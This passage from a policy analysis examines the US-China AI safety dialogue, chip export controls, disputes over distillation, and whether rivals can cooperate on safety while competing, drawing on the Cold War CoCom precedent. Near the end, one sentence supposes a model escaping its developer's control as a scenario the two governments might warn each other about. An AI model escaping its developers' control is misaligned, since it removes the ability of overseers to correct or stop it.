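The US government has kept chips out of the AI dialogue, at least officially. Greer said before the September summit that chip controls were not on the AI agenda, and neither government's September text mentions them. In his 10 November speech, Bessent listed the incident channel, model testing and human judgment as subjects for the talks. There is no report that officials discussed distillation in New York or the presidents in Shenzhen. The only known official exchange on it took place in Chengdu, two months before the renewed dialogue began.

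China has not accepted this separation. Guo said the chip rule ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", and the commerce ministry said it departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Neither said which promise they thought the United States had broken. None of the eight outcomes China published in September concerns chips, so Guo and the ministry were probably referring to the broad commitments to stability, respect and fairness. That reading would let China treat almost any new American restriction as a breach.

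The separation is also weak on the American side. The Commerce Department normally issues export controls, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had publicly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, also leads the talks with China on AI. Chinese officials who discuss safety with him are talking to the head of a department that has just helped to cut off their companies' computing power.

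### The argument over talking while competing

#### Whether controls destroy the trust that talks need

Zhou Mi's complaint about American threats reflects the view that export controls and cooperation are incompatible. George Chen of The Asia Group made a similar point in September, saying that Beijing's belief that the United States is trying to contain China would affect how quickly the two countries worked together. Xi had raised the issue with Trump more politely, saying the two countries should not guard against each other.

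The events of these months support this view only in part. China came to New York less than two weeks after rejecting the distillation accusation. Xi met Trump at the airport two days after his ministries had condemned the chip rule, and then repeated his call for human control of AI. Neither meeting would have gone ahead if trust had been a condition for talking.

The missing November session is better evidence for Zhou and Chen's view. China may have refused to send officials after the announcement, but the rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the officials had not met in the first half of November, before it came out. Controls more plausibly limit what China will agree to than stop it from attending. A government that expects new restrictions has little reason to reveal how its companies train or test their models.

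#### Whether talks help China

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, suspects that China wants to use safety talks to win concessions on chips. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment favours talks but partly shares this worry, and has warned against trading chips for safety.

The United States tightened its export controls during the dialogue, and no source reports that it offered to relax any of them in return for a promise on AI. It did suspend its restrictions on companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, but as part of the trade truce. The H200 policy dates from January, four months before Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI. China cannot have learned much from the dialogue, because officials have held only one known session, within a day of trade talks.

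McGuire advised holding a narrow dialogue while tightening controls, and the US government has more or less done so. The United States has given up little, but the approach has not produced much safety. His critics could answer that a dialogue from which China gets nothing will not last. He could reply that China should want the talks anyway because it too fears AI-enabled attacks. The next few months will test this disagreement better than the last three did, because the chip rule had barely taken effect by early December.

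#### Whether rivals need talks most

Bessent has defended combining dialogue with rivalry, telling CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology want the two governments to get used to talking before a crisis. The Brookings Institution attributes its long-running unofficial dialogue with Chinese scholars to mutual interest rather than trust.

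The Cold War is the best evidence that export controls need not prevent rivals from cooperating on safety. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a joint system of export controls, known as CoCom, that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. During those years, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, agreed to report nuclear accidents and opened their risk reduction centres.

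The comparison has a weakness, though. The Soviet Union built its nuclear weapons without American parts, so CoCom did not threaten the forces under negotiation. Chinese developers do rely on American chips to build the models that the dialogue concerns. Safety and competition are harder to separate in this case, because Chinese officials who explain how they test a model for hacking ability also reveal something about how good it is.

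This problem affects some parts of the dialogue more than others. A country can warn a distrusted rival that a model has escaped its developer's control without revealing how the developer trained it. Bessent also wants the two sides to compare methods for testing frontier models, which requires each to disclose much more while the other is trying to overtake it or hold it back.
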